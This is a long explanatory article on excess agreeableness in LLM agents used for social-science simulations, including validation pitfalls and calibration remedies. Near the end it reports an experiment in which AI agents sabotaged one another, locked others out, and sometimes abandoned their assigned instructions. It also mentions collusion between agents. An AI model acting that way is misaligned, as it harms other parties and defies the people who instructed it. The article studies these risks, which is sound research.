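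An agent can be helpful to its own team and still be aggressive towards another country. It loses nothing by agreeing with a teammate, but giving way to an opponent may mean failing at its assigned task.

Agents' tendency to agree could even contribute to escalation. In Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, longer discussions also led teams to choose more actions in total and made passive options, such as holding fire at all costs, less likely. If every player can suggest actions and nobody objects, the list grows, as Isabella's party plans did in Smallville. Restraint is then unlikely, because it requires somebody to reject a suggestion.

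Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a longer discussion may instead lead to action because it gives a model more text in which to argue for acting. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by counting how many of the players' suggestions the team adopts. They would also need to run each player as a separate agent. In Zhou and colleagues' haggling experiment, characters agreed far more often when one model wrote both sides, so some of the agreement in these teams probably comes from one model writing every player.

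## When does excess cooperation invalidate a social-science simulation?

Excess cooperation most undermines conclusions about how much people cooperate and about conflicts that start when somebody refuses. A comparison between two situations can still be valid, but only if the agents are too cooperative by about the same amount in both, and often they aren't. Even agents that match people's average level of cooperation can respond to a policy quite differently from people.

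### Wrong levels and wrong effects

Suppose a policy raises cooperation among people from 40% to 55%. If simulated agents are always 20 percentage points too cooperative, they go from 60% to 75%. The simulation gets the level wrong, but it still shows that the policy adds 15 points. But if the agents start at 90%, they can gain at most 10 points, so the simulation will understate the policy's effect.

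The general rule is:

simulated effect = human effect + (excess with the policy − excess without it)

Excess cooperation distorts a simulated policy effect when the size of the excess changes with the policy. For example, if a policy raises cooperation among people from 40% to 55%, its effect is 15 points. Agents that cooperate 20 points more than people both with and without the policy still show a 15-point effect. But agents that go from 90% to 95% show an effect of only 5 points, because their excess is 50 points without the policy and 40 with it.

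Excess cooperation can invalidate a conclusion that depends on a threshold, even if the excess is the same with and without the policy being tested. If a village irrigation system needs 70% of farmers to help maintain it, real participation might fall short with or without the policy. But if 75% of the simulated farmers helped under the policy, researchers would recommend it even though it would not keep the real system running.

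The amount of excess cooperation often varies between conditions. In Gao and Raffo's comparison, people cooperated about half as often with changing partners as with a fixed one, while the small model Phi cooperated more with changing partners. Phi's average over the two conditions was still 39%, close to people's 42%, so a researcher who checked only that average could have chosen Phi even though it reversed the effect of changing partners.

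Simulated agents had little room to improve in a repeat of one group experiment. In the original, groups of five people had to pool facts that only some members knew, and an AI facilitator raised the number of facts they mentioned by 2.9 out of 30. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) repeated this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing all five members. Without a facilitator, the simulated groups already mentioned 27.24 facts on average, so the facilitator could add at most 2.76. It added 1.02, so the ceiling explains only part of the shortfall relative to the human groups.

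*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests on a much larger scale whether models that give realistic answers also estimate effects accurately. It uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of eleven interventions about climate change or none. Three small, older models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the error in the answers was almost unrelated to the error in the effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

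Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers increased the error in the effects in eight of nine comparisons. The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed or supported. In the human data, belief in climate change hardly predicted action (a correlation of 0.11), but in one model's data the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. The model seems to have inferred people's behaviour from their attitudes. A simulation that does this would overstate what a persuasive message achieves. These were separate survey answers, though, so the study can't show what happens when agents influence each other.

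### Why a matching total is weak evidence

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, from June 2026, replaced people with agents in a prisoner's dilemma on a network. The 625 players were arranged on a grid, and each saw what its four neighbours had done and earned in the previous round. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

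The researchers tried nine open models and continued with Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to people's. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among people. On the grid, the agents cooperated less than people did, at 29% compared with 37%.

The individual agents were much less like people. Their cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 points, compared with 17 among people. After an agent cooperated, its chance of cooperating again, given its neighbours' choices, differed from the human figure by 39 points on average. After an agent defected, it responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people.

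Some of the group-level resemblance comes from picking the best of nine models. The resemblance also held on a second network, where the number of neighbours varied. On that network, however, identical players who cooperated at random, at people's average rate, reproduced the spread of individual behaviour slightly better than the agents did.

Matching a real population's total is weak evidence that a simulation uses the right rules, because many different rules can produce the same total. If 40% of a population cooperates, that 40% might always cooperate while the rest never do, or everyone might cooperate when enough neighbours did so last time. Publishing the neighbours' choices could greatly change how much the second population cooperates, but it would not affect the first. Taillandier and colleagues point out that this is an old problem in simulation, but that researchers can at least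 inspect and reject the rules of conventional agents. They cannot inspect a language model's rule this way because it is hidden in the model's weights.

A simulated effect can match the human one and still be weak evidence that the simulation is valid. A common test counts the two as matching if they are close enough, allowing for sampling error. When the human effect is small, a simulation that shows no effect can pass. An agent that cooperates under every condition shows no effect, so it would appear to replicate any experiment in which the treatment barely changed cooperation.

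Shao and colleagues checked how often this matters in GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 passed the test on 58 of 156 comparisons, but a guess of zero would also have passed on 42 of those. The guess failed on the other 16, compared with about 1.6 such cases expected from a model that ignored the treatments. The predictions contained real information, but the number of passes greatly exaggerated how much.

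In another of their tests, a message told people that 79% of Americans think people in the US should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed intentions to speak up, either among people or in Claude Sonnet 5.5's simulated responses, so the simulation passed on that outcome. But it changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated beliefs by only 0.065, so the simulation badly underestimated that effect.

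### Predicting a finding and reproducing it

A model can also know what an experiment found and still fail to reproduce it. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. Suppose 25% of people believe cooperation is worthwhile, a policy raises that share to 75%, and people cooperate only if they believe this. Their cooperation rate then rises from 25% to 75%. Agents that hold the same beliefs but always cooperate stay at 100%.

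A study in November 2026 tested eight recent models on 30 classic social experiments. The researchers asked each model directly which way an intervention would change the outcome, then ran the experiment with agents, changing only that factor, and measured the effect of the agents' actions. The score was the share of runs with the right direction minus the share with the wrong one.

The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it predicted the effects but 0.453 when its agents had to produce them. Across the eight models, simulations got the direction of the effect right in 49% to 66% of runs and reversed it in 21% to 35%. The remaining runs showed no effect.

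Lack of information doesn't seem to be the main problem. Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised its score only to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues also checked that each simulated environment could produce the human result under suitable rules. Effects were harder to reproduce when more steps lay between the intervention and the outcome, such as when the result built up over many rounds. This is consistent with small errors accumulating as agents interact.

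The 21% to 35% probably includes some noise, because the study counted any difference from zero, however tiny, as an effect. It also treated one classic study as the correct answer for each experiment, though some of those findings may not hold everywhere. It did not measure how many of the failures came from over-cooperation. The study is strong evidence that a model's good answers about human behaviour don't validate its agents, but weaker evidence about why the agents fail.

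### Rerunning published simulations

Some published results come from the way researchers set up the simulation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) proposes six requirements for studies that draw conclusions about human societies.

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to totals that the researcher supplies |
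| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of what has happened |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result |
| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the experiment is testing |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data on people, not only with a theory |

Of the 42 studies examined, 34 gave enough detail to judge. All but three broke at least one principle. When five models read the studies' instructions, they correctly identified the purpose of the experiment 47.6% of the time. The models also flagged excessive steering in 65.3% of cases, though this figure is probably too high because they often counted ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

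Zhou and colleagues then reran five of the simulations with the faults corrected:

- In a study of fake news, the prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.
- In a study of friends and enemies, agents had tended to form the stable triangles that a well-known theory predicts, such as two friends with a common enemy. When they had to work out who was friendly from conversation, the share of stable triangles fell from 61% to 34%.
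- In a game of telephone, the prompt had told agents to pass the message on as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the message changed much faster.
- In a study of herding, agents had seen how many others chose each answer. When they had to learn this from a discussion, they switched to the majority's answer much less often, and in some settings hardly at all.
- In a study of how social networks grow, agents had chosen friends from a list showing how many friends each candidate had. When they got to know each other by talking instead, the network came closer to real data from Twitter.

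The herding result suggests that some reported conformity comes from presenting opinions as a count. But most of these reruns show only that the original result was fragile. Without human data from the same task, nobody can tell whether 34% or 61% stable triangles is more realistic.

Removing instructions from a prompt also leaves the model's own tendencies in place. In the fake-news rerun, agents often asked for independent verification, which sounds more like a careful assistant than a typical reader of gossip. Smallville was one of the three studies that satisfied all six principles, yet its agents were still too agreeable. The principles help prevent researchers from building in a result, but they don't remove the model's own bias.

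### Can simulations still be useful?

Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. Anthis, Liu and colleagues consider them tractable in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They point out that GPT-4's predictions explained 91% of the variation in effects across the same 70 survey experiments, after adjusting for measurement error. Agents built from interviews with 1,052 people also reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For now, the paper recommends using simulations in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms.

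Shao and colleagues' reanalysis gives this view some support. GPT-4's raw predictions reduced the squared error by only 10% compared with guessing zero every time. Rescaling them using the other studies raised the reduction to 66%. The size of the predictions was off fairly consistently, and researchers can correct such an error with enough human data. But GPT-4 was predicting survey results, which is easier than running a society of agents. Anthis and colleagues also concede that sycophancy may be harder to fix than the other problems, because it follows directly from training models to be helpful.

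Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that models tend to play an "average persona" and vary too little, and that this should limit what researchers conclude. If the average is right but the variation is too small, a study can still describe broad patterns in a group, such as whether opinions cluster, but not exact proportions or individual lives. If the average is wrong too, as it is in a population of over-cooperative agents, researchers may learn little about people from the simulation.

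Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential studies and found that 14 compared the agents' average behaviour with some human benchmark, but only nine checked variation. Most of those nine found that the agents varied less than people do. Eighteen of the 21 limited their claims to broad group patterns, which Wu and colleagues consider appropriate.

However, simulations can be unreliable even for broad patterns, such as the direction of an effect. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, simulations performed worst on networks and communication, with an average score of 0.011. On these topics, they reversed the effect of an intervention about as often as they got it right.

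Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object to something more basic. A good model leaves things out so that researchers can see what causes what, and agents that talk like real people put all the detail back. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads:

new adopters = (p + q × share who have adopted) × share who haven't

Here p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. If p = 0.01, q = 0.15 and half the population has already adopted, another 4.25% of the population adopts in the next year. If people influence each other twice as much, so that q = 0.30, 8% adopts.

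Zeng and colleagues imagine replacing this with conversations between characters such as Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. The researcher has to decide how long they talk, keep them on the subject and tell them what to remember. Stony might adopt the product after Novy falsely tells him that he has already seen how well it works. A researcher could correct excessive agreeableness in the Bass model by lowering q, but the conversations have no single number to adjust.

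This objection would remain even if agents behaved exactly like people. But it is a thought experiment, and it overstates how hard it is to find causes. Researchers can change one factor and rerun a simulation, as Zheng and colleagues did. That may not be enough, because GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 when they reworded the general instructions without changing their meaning. A researcher could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of policy. Zeng and colleagues still see good uses for language-model agents in training, role-play and research on how people argue.

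### Which studies are most at risk?

Studies of polarisation are at high risk because agents may converge whatever the researcher does. If they do, a proposed remedy will seem to work. A control group without the remedy helps, but if its agents also converge, there may be no division left to reduce. Taillandier and colleagues warn that safety training can suppress partisan conflict and produce an artificial consensus.

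Excess cooperation can also leave too little crime to test a policy meant to reduce it. The Claude town in Emergence World had no crimes for a new policing policy to reduce, while the Gemini town had hundreds under the same rules. A simulated crime rate may therefore depend more on the choice of model than on the policy.

Strikes depend on a few people who are willing to act first. Wu and colleagues cite Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold models, in which people join once enough others have. In a group of 100 workers, one might be willing to strike alone, another might join a single striker, another might need two, and so on up to 99. Each new striker brings in the next, and all 100 walk out. If every worker instead needs the average number, about 50, nobody starts. A simulation whose agents have the right average threshold but too little variation would therefore fail to reproduce the strike.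 Agreeableness makes prediction even harder, because it could make workers give in to their employer or follow their colleagues.

Bargaining outcomes depend on who gives way. If simulated sellers reveal their lowest price, the resulting prices will be wrong, and the simulation may also fail to show the value of a policy that strengthens the seller's position. If agents keep making concessions, deadlocks and lawsuits are likely to be too rare.

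Excess cooperation is less likely to invalidate a simulation when nobody will treat the result as a fact about people. A simulation can help a researcher find confusing questions before running a survey, or think of unexpected reactions to a policy, though it may miss hostile ones. Training exercises don't need to match how common each behavior is either, but a simulated rival who concedes too easily gives a negotiator poor practice.

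A finding that goes against the bias is also safer. If agents that usually cooperate more than people still exhaust a shared fishery, there is reason to suspect the fishery's rules. But the researcher first has to show that these particular agents over-cooperate in similar games, because many models don't.

Simulations of markets, reputation and labour scored highest in Zheng and colleagues' tests, averaging 0.533. That average comes from only three experiments and is too low to justify skipping a comparison with people.

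### What to check in a published simulation

1. Does the study compare the agents with people in the same situation, both with and without the intervention? A match in one condition says nothing about the effect.
2. How close were the agents to 0% or 100% before the intervention? If they had less room to change than people did, a weak effect means little.
3. Would a guess of "no effect" have passed the same test? It passes if the size of the human effect plus 1.645 times its standard error is below the allowed difference. For the message about global warming, that is 0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053, well below the allowed 0.10.
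4. Was the human experiment precise enough? The facilitator experiment had 70 groups in each condition, and even a perfect simulation could not have shown a match closer than 1.33 facts, almost half the effect.
5. Do individual agents vary as much as people, and do they respond similarly when others cooperate or defect?
6. Did the researchers publish the full prompts? Readers should look for instructions to compromise, agree or show the behaviour that the study claims to discover. The researchers should also have asked the model what it thinks the experiment is about.
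7. Does the result survive rewording the prompt, changing the model and repeating the run?
8. Does the interaction matter? Running each agent alone is one test of whether a consensus is genuine. Taillandier and colleagues suggest another, which is to replace the agents with simple ones that make the same choices equally often but ignore each other. If the group ends up in the same place, the conversations explain nothing.
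9. Did the researchers decide in advance what would count as a match, and did they report every outcome they measured?

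## How can researchers make agents disagree as people do?

The most promising remedies use records of what people actually chose. Rewriting the agents' character descriptions takes much less work and can make them argue, but the same personality change can increase disagreement in one model and reduce it in another. It is harder to make agents disagree about as often as people do, and for similar reasons, in situations they weren't tuned for.

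### Richer personas and conflicting interests

In Smallville, Isabella might have turned down the networking event if her persona had said that she refuses most suggestions, or if the café had only fifteen seats and she had already promised them to friends. The second version is usually better because it gives her a reason to refuse without telling her to. Researchers can then see whether she and the guest quarrel, compromise or drop the subject.

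The interests have to conflict in practice, though. In Gao and Raffo's game, Qwen had little reason to stop cooperating even with a selfish goal, because it earned 300 points with a fixed partner, compared with an average of 212 for people. A selfish goal matters more when the other player is hard to satisfy.

Researchers can also vary the agents' personalities. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of small social networks, nearly all with a hundred agents. The prompts described each agent's level of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The agents posted and replied for thirty rounds on topics such as gun control, and answered private questions about their opinions along the way.

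In the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, raising average agreeableness cut the variance of opinions by more than a third, but the agents settled on a more extreme position than before. They also replied to opponents less often, in 25 of 598 replies compared with 72 of 435 in the ordinary society, although plenty of opponents remained.

Varying the agents' personalities more, while keeping the average the same, increased disagreement and led to more replies between opponents. This is a good reason not to give every character a similar, pleasant persona.

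Lowering agreeableness, the more obvious remedy, had inconsistent effects. It slightly reduced the variance of opinions when agents discussed two topics but raised it when they discussed six. Most effects of single traits did not carry over to other models. High agreeableness reduced disagreement in Llama and Qwen2.5 14B but increased it in Qwen2.5 7B. Varied personalities did not increase disagreement in Qwen2.5 7B.

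A realistic mix of personalities doesn't guarantee realistic disagreement. When Bin Tareaf copied the personality mix from a survey of 320,128 people, the simulated society became the most insular in the study. The survey respondents were volunteers and probably more open and altruistic than average. The study also had no human society for comparison, so nobody knows how wrong this result is.

Researchers can copy two checks from the study. The first is to measure how far apart agents score on a personality questionnaire, as well as whether they score in the right order. With Llama 3.2 3B, agents' agreeableness scores followed the intended order almost perfectly but differed by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and the simulated societies hardly differed. The second check is to ask agents about something neutral, such as pizza toppings. With Qwen2.5 14B, societies that gave more varied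 answers about pizza also gave more extreme answers about politics, so some of the apparent polarisation was just a more emphatic way of answering.

### The danger of ordering a quarrel

The quickest way to make agents disagree is to tell them to. Prompts that order agents to show confirmation bias do keep their opinions from converging, but then the experimenter has written the result into the prompt. Suppose a researcher tells agents to argue about immigration and then tests a new rule for moderating the discussion. If the agents keep arguing, they may just be following the prompt, and if they stop, the rule may only have been a stronger instruction. Neither outcome reveals much about how people would respond to the rule.

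*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) gives a simple example of the same mistake. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. If people with $20 give away between $6 and $9, the prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" will match them, but that instruction makes no sense for a player with only $5. Setting aside half of the human answers as a test won't expose the problem, because those answers come from the same $20 game.

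A prompt such as "you are self-interested but fair" describes a motive, so it can apply to other sums and other games. But "fair" already suggests something about the offer, so the real test is whether the prompt still works when the situation changes. Manning and Horton found that agents based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched people in one version of a game but not in others.

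### Describing the decision and guiding the reasoning

An agent may also behave unlike a person because it has misunderstood the situation. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (January 2026), Kong, Jin and Zhang tested two additions to a prompt, one that described the experiment more fully and one that told the agent how to reason about it.

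Their simplest case was a survey about buying groceries at different prices. GPT-4o often refused free products, apparently because it treated the price as a mistake or a trick. When the prompt stated that the study varied prices deliberately, the model bought the most when prices were lowest, as people do.

In the harder main experiment, participants had $4 and could queue for a product worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability. Each unit of waiting cost $1. In one condition, nobody knew the product's value. In the other, about half the participants did, so the rest could treat a queue as a sign that the product was good and an empty queue as a sign that it wasn't.

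With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o did not use this hint. It calculated that the product was worth $1.75 on average, so it bought after a wait of one unit and never after a longer one. Describing both conditions made it more cautious about an empty queue, but it still inferred nothing from other people's purchases. It did so only when a further instruction told it to start with a belief, consider what the visible cue implied and update the belief.

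The agents then reproduced the direction of both main findings, but not their sizes. By the study's statistical measure, the drop in buying at an empty queue was at most half as large as in three experiments with people. The other effect was almost twice the largest human estimate.

The instruction about reasoning also comes close to specifying the result. Kong and colleagues based such instructions on the original researchers' explanations of their findings. In a crowdfunding experiment, they told agents to calculate probabilities with Bayes' rule, which few people do when they invest a dollar. The agents may therefore have reached the same result as people by reasoning differently. For a new experiment, Kong and colleagues suggest basing the instruction on a pilot study in which people think aloud.

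Describing the conditions also tells the model what the experiment is comparing, which Zhou and colleagues' principles for social simulation prohibit. A cautious researcher could start by explaining only what a participant would need to know, such as that a price of zero is genuine. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the main findings of all three experiments with only the description of the conditions, so stronger models may not need guidance on how to reason.

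### Training on personality data

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could in principle produce characters whose personalities don't depend on a few adjectives in a prompt. Krabbe and Shi (September 2026) tested this in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* by training two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, on about 582,000 pieces of text. These were mostly forum posts by people who had stated their Myers-Briggs type. About an eighth came from everyday dialogues that a classifier had labelled by type.

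The models then wrote conversations between characters with assigned types. In one scene, two neighbours met in a supermarket during an epidemic, and only one was wearing a mask. Three other models read each conversation and guessed the characters' types.

Training mostly made the types harder to recognise. For the original Ministral, the judges correctly told introverts from extraverts 60% of the time. For its two trained versions, they were right 46% and 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The forum posts also affected the style. For example, one character sharply criticised another and then signed off with "Love you lots!"

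This is weak evidence against personality training in general. The judges often disagreed with each other, and on one of the four traits their agreement was close to chance. Recognisable characters also aren't necessarily realistic. A caricature of an extravert is easy to identify, and agents in the basketball jersey dispute already exaggerated agreeableness. Still, researchers have little reason to expect personality-labelled posts to fix over-cooperation, because the posts show how people write online, not when people refuse, retaliate or give in.

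### Training on human choices

Records of human choices are closer to what a simulation needs. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They trained models to predict each person's answer from what the person had read and from details such as age, gender and politics.

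They scored the results with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. Suppose half of a group cooperates 20% of the time and the other half 80%. Agents that all cooperate 50% of the time have the right average, but the distance is 30 points because each agent would have to move that far.

Training brought the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 26% closer to people's in studies it had never seen, 13% better than GPT-4o. The improvement was 71% when the model had trained on some conditions of a study and had to predict the others. The gains carry over to new situations, but they are much smaller when the whole study is new.

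Even the 71% may overstate what the model learned, because two conditions of one study usually ask the same question. A model can improve by learning how people generally answer that question, without learning what the treatment changes. Li and Ji's climate study showed how easily a model can predict answers well while getting the treatment effects wrong. The data were also individual survey answers, so better scores don't show that the model would retaliate like a person after twenty rounds with a cheating partner.

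The training method also matters. Ordinary fine-tuning on people's answers best matched the spread of answers in a group, while DPO best predicted individuals' answers. For a simulated population, the spread is usually more important.

Collecting new data may not be very expensive, because training on as little as 10% of an experiment's data reduced the error for its other participants by 13%. A researcher simulating a village could run a small study with real villagers and train on the results. However, Kong and colleagues point out that human data is hardest to get for the complex situations where simulations would be most useful.

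### Base models and decision models

Shapira and colleagues found that base models usually predict people's moves better once a game has some history, but these models are awkward to use. They only continue text, so the researcher has to write a document that the character's next move would naturally continue, such as a transcript that breaks off after Isabella's name. The model may then also write the guest's reply, or start a new scene. Base models are also badly suited to parts of the Smallville design that need an answer in a fixed form, such as the importance ratings.

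For a simple choice, the researcher can use the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers instead of the text it generates. If the model assigns 30% to "cooperate", 10% to "defect" and 60% to everything else, rescaling the first two to total 100% gives a cooperation rate of 75%. But that rate is based on only 40% of the model's original probability.

Asking again until the answer is valid can bias the results. Suppose a character would cooperate half the time, but the model uses the required format in 90% of its cooperative answers and only 60% of its defections, because it tends to add an angry remark when it defects. Out of 100 first attempts, 45 are valid cooperations and 30 are valid defections, so the recorded cooperation rate is 60% instead of 50%. Gao and Raffo discarded invalid answers this way, even though most of their models had been instruction-tuned. Researchers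 who do this should report how many answers they discarded and what those answers contained.

A base model may also be no less cooperative, since some small base models contribute to a shared pool nearly every time. As a compromise, researchers could have a base model make the choices and a post-trained model write the dialogue, but the character's words may then contradict its actions.

Decision models are a newer option. They read a description and a list of choices and return a probability for each choice, without writing any text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten of them with eight language models. The four strongest decision models came closer to the spread of human answers in a spending survey, in economic games and in a field experiment with job applicants.

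The applicants had chosen between an ordinary office job and one with another arrangement, such as flexible hours, at different wages. As the wage gap changed, people's choices shifted gradually, as did those of the strong decision models, but language models switched abruptly. A population of such agents would agree almost unanimously at most wages, which is unrealistic but not a result of politeness.

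In the games, language models were better at giving the most typical human answer. Saxena and colleagues measured this separately, by checking how often a model's answer is more common among people than a randomly chosen person's answer. Suppose 50% of people give half their money away, 30% give nothing and 20% give a quarter. A model that always gives half wins 50% of these comparisons and a random person wins only 31%, so the model seems more human than people do even though its answers never vary.

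Decision models were also about ten times faster than the fastest language model, so they could make large simulations cheaper. However, they can't hold a conversation. The study also tested separate decisions, so it doesn't show how the models treat a partner over repeated rounds.

### Turning a trait up or down

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to adjust a trait directly. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this for altruism in Qwen2.5 7B. They had the model answer fifty moral dilemmas, sometimes with instructions to be altruistic and sometimes with instructions to be selfish. As with the Assistant Axis, the difference between the two sets of average activations gave a direction, here from selfish to altruistic, which they added to the activations in one layer while the model played:

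new activations = old activations + β × altruism direction

In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 at β = 0 and $55 at β = 3.

Reducing over-cooperation requires the opposite adjustment, which worked much less well. Negative values made the model slightly more selfish down to about β = −2, but below that it began to give more again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model. This was also a fairly hard test, because a model that gives only $15 has little generosity to remove. Stronger adjustments in either direction made the text less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

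The model's choices also did not always match its words. When they increased its forgiveness, the model talked more about second chances but sent less money in a game about trusting someone who had cheated before. Anyone who tunes agents by reading their conversations could therefore produce agents that talk as intended but don't act that way.

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, used a similar method in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and measured three responses to defection:

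- how often the agent cooperates with a partner who always defects
- how often it retaliates after a defection
- how often it forgives a partner who defects and then cooperates again

Without adjustment, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model typically retaliated every time and never forgave. Increasing its agreeableness cut retaliation from 100% to 25% and raised forgiveness from zero to 75%, but it also raised cooperation with the opponent that always defected from zero to 44%. Because the unadjusted model was too harsh, a moderate increase in agreeableness might have made it behave more like people. Whether a trait needs to go up or down depends on the model, and researchers can find out only by comparing the model's behavior with people's.

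### A calibration procedure

Manning and Horton fit agents to one game and then tested them on others. In the first game, players ask for an amount of money and win a bonus if they ask for exactly one unit less than their opponent. Manning and Horton wrote prompts for different depths of strategic reasoning and used fewer than 200 human answers to find the mix of prompts that best matched them. In four new games, this mix had 53% to 73% less error than agents without such prompts.

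They then generated 883,320 further games, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as agents without the prompts did. The test covered only people's initial play, but researchers could adapt the procedure to cooperation over many rounds.

In the experiment that Gao and Raffo copied, people cooperated about 56% of the time with a fixed partner. A researcher could simulate it with three personas: one generous, one that returns whatever treatment it gets, and one self-interested. In an example with invented figures, these personas cooperate 90%, 60% and 10% of the time, and the reciprocal persona cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and 20% after a defection, while the other two don't react.

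| Mix of generous, reciprocal and self-interested agents | Average cooperation | Spread between agents (standard deviation) | Drop after a partner's defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 92%, 8% | 56% | 14 points | 55 points |
| 57.5%, 0%, 42.5% | 56% | 40 points | 0 points |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 56% | 26 points | 36 points |

All three mixes match the human average. If the human records show a spread of 27 points and a drop of 35, only the last mix is close to both. The researcher should then run that mix and adjust the proportions if necessary, because agents may behave differently when they meet other types.

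The researcher then freezes the prompts and proportions and tests them on another human dataset. The grid dilemma in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* would be a demanding test because each player faces several partners at once. The human players there cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a spread of 17 points. The researcher should decide in advance how closely the agents must match the human data, perhaps within 5 points for the average and the spread and within 10 for the response to defection. If the agents cooperate 50% of the time, the remedy has failed, however well it fitted the first game. If the researcher adjusts the prompts until the agents match the grid data too, that data becomes training data, and the researcher needs a third dataset for the test.

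Researchers need to take particular care when testing how agents respond to defection, because forgiving agents may meet fewer defections than people did. They can show an agent the exact history that a person saw and compare the agent's next move with the person's. They should also have the agents play whole games on their own, since small errors can accumulate over many rounds.

If agents pass such a test, researchers can have some confidence in how they will behave in similar situations. Manning and Horton could estimate their agents' accuracy across all 883,320 games because they had sampled from those games at random. Nobody has a list of everything that might happen in a simulated town to sample from, so a researcher has to argue that the town's conflicts resemble the games in which the agents passed the test.

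## Does an agreeable disposition make AI agents safer?

An agreeable disposition makes agents less likely to fight each other, but it doesn't protect everyone who depends on them. A cheat can exploit an agent that always cooperates, and customers pay more when rival sellers cooperate on prices. An agent that does whatever anyone asks is also easy to misuse. Cooperating only with those who cooperate in return avoids some of these problems, but it can lead to feuds.

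### Willing, able and obedient

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but pursue it in incompatible ways. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and harmful to somebody else.

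Conflict in this sense includes mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma as well as violence. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) also uses the term for crime in a simulated society.

A willingness to cooperate helps mainly with conflict. It does little about miscoordination, where agents want to cooperate but fail to coordinate their actions. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, two old GPT-3.5 models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The model trained on American driving rules pulled over to the right, and the one trained on Indian rules pulled over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

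Greater skill doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since a more capable agent can make peace but can also use force more quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model, the agents soon treated each other's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but in some of these, one agent had locked out the others before reversing the lockout.

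Cooperating with other agents can also conflict with obeying instructions. The agents in this experiment were following their instructions when they sabotaged each other. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents cooperated instead by agreeing to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losers then disobeyed their instructions by giving up the language they specified. Whether that is safer depends on whether the people who gave the instructions would have accepted the contest.

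### The case for agreeable agents

People will give their agents conflicting goals, and instructions rarely cover what to do when another agent gets in the way. As Hammond and colleagues point out, agents can therefore conflict even when each serves its own user perfectly. An agent that avoids harm, shares and follows rules by default has a reason to compromise even in situations nobody anticipated.

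Hammond and colleagues suggest reducing traits such as vengefulness and zero-sum thinking, the assumption that one side can gain only if another loses. Developers could do this by changing the human-written training data or the training process itself. In earlier experiments with much simpler learning agents, researchers improved cooperation in social dilemmas by giving the agents a dislike of unequal outcomes.

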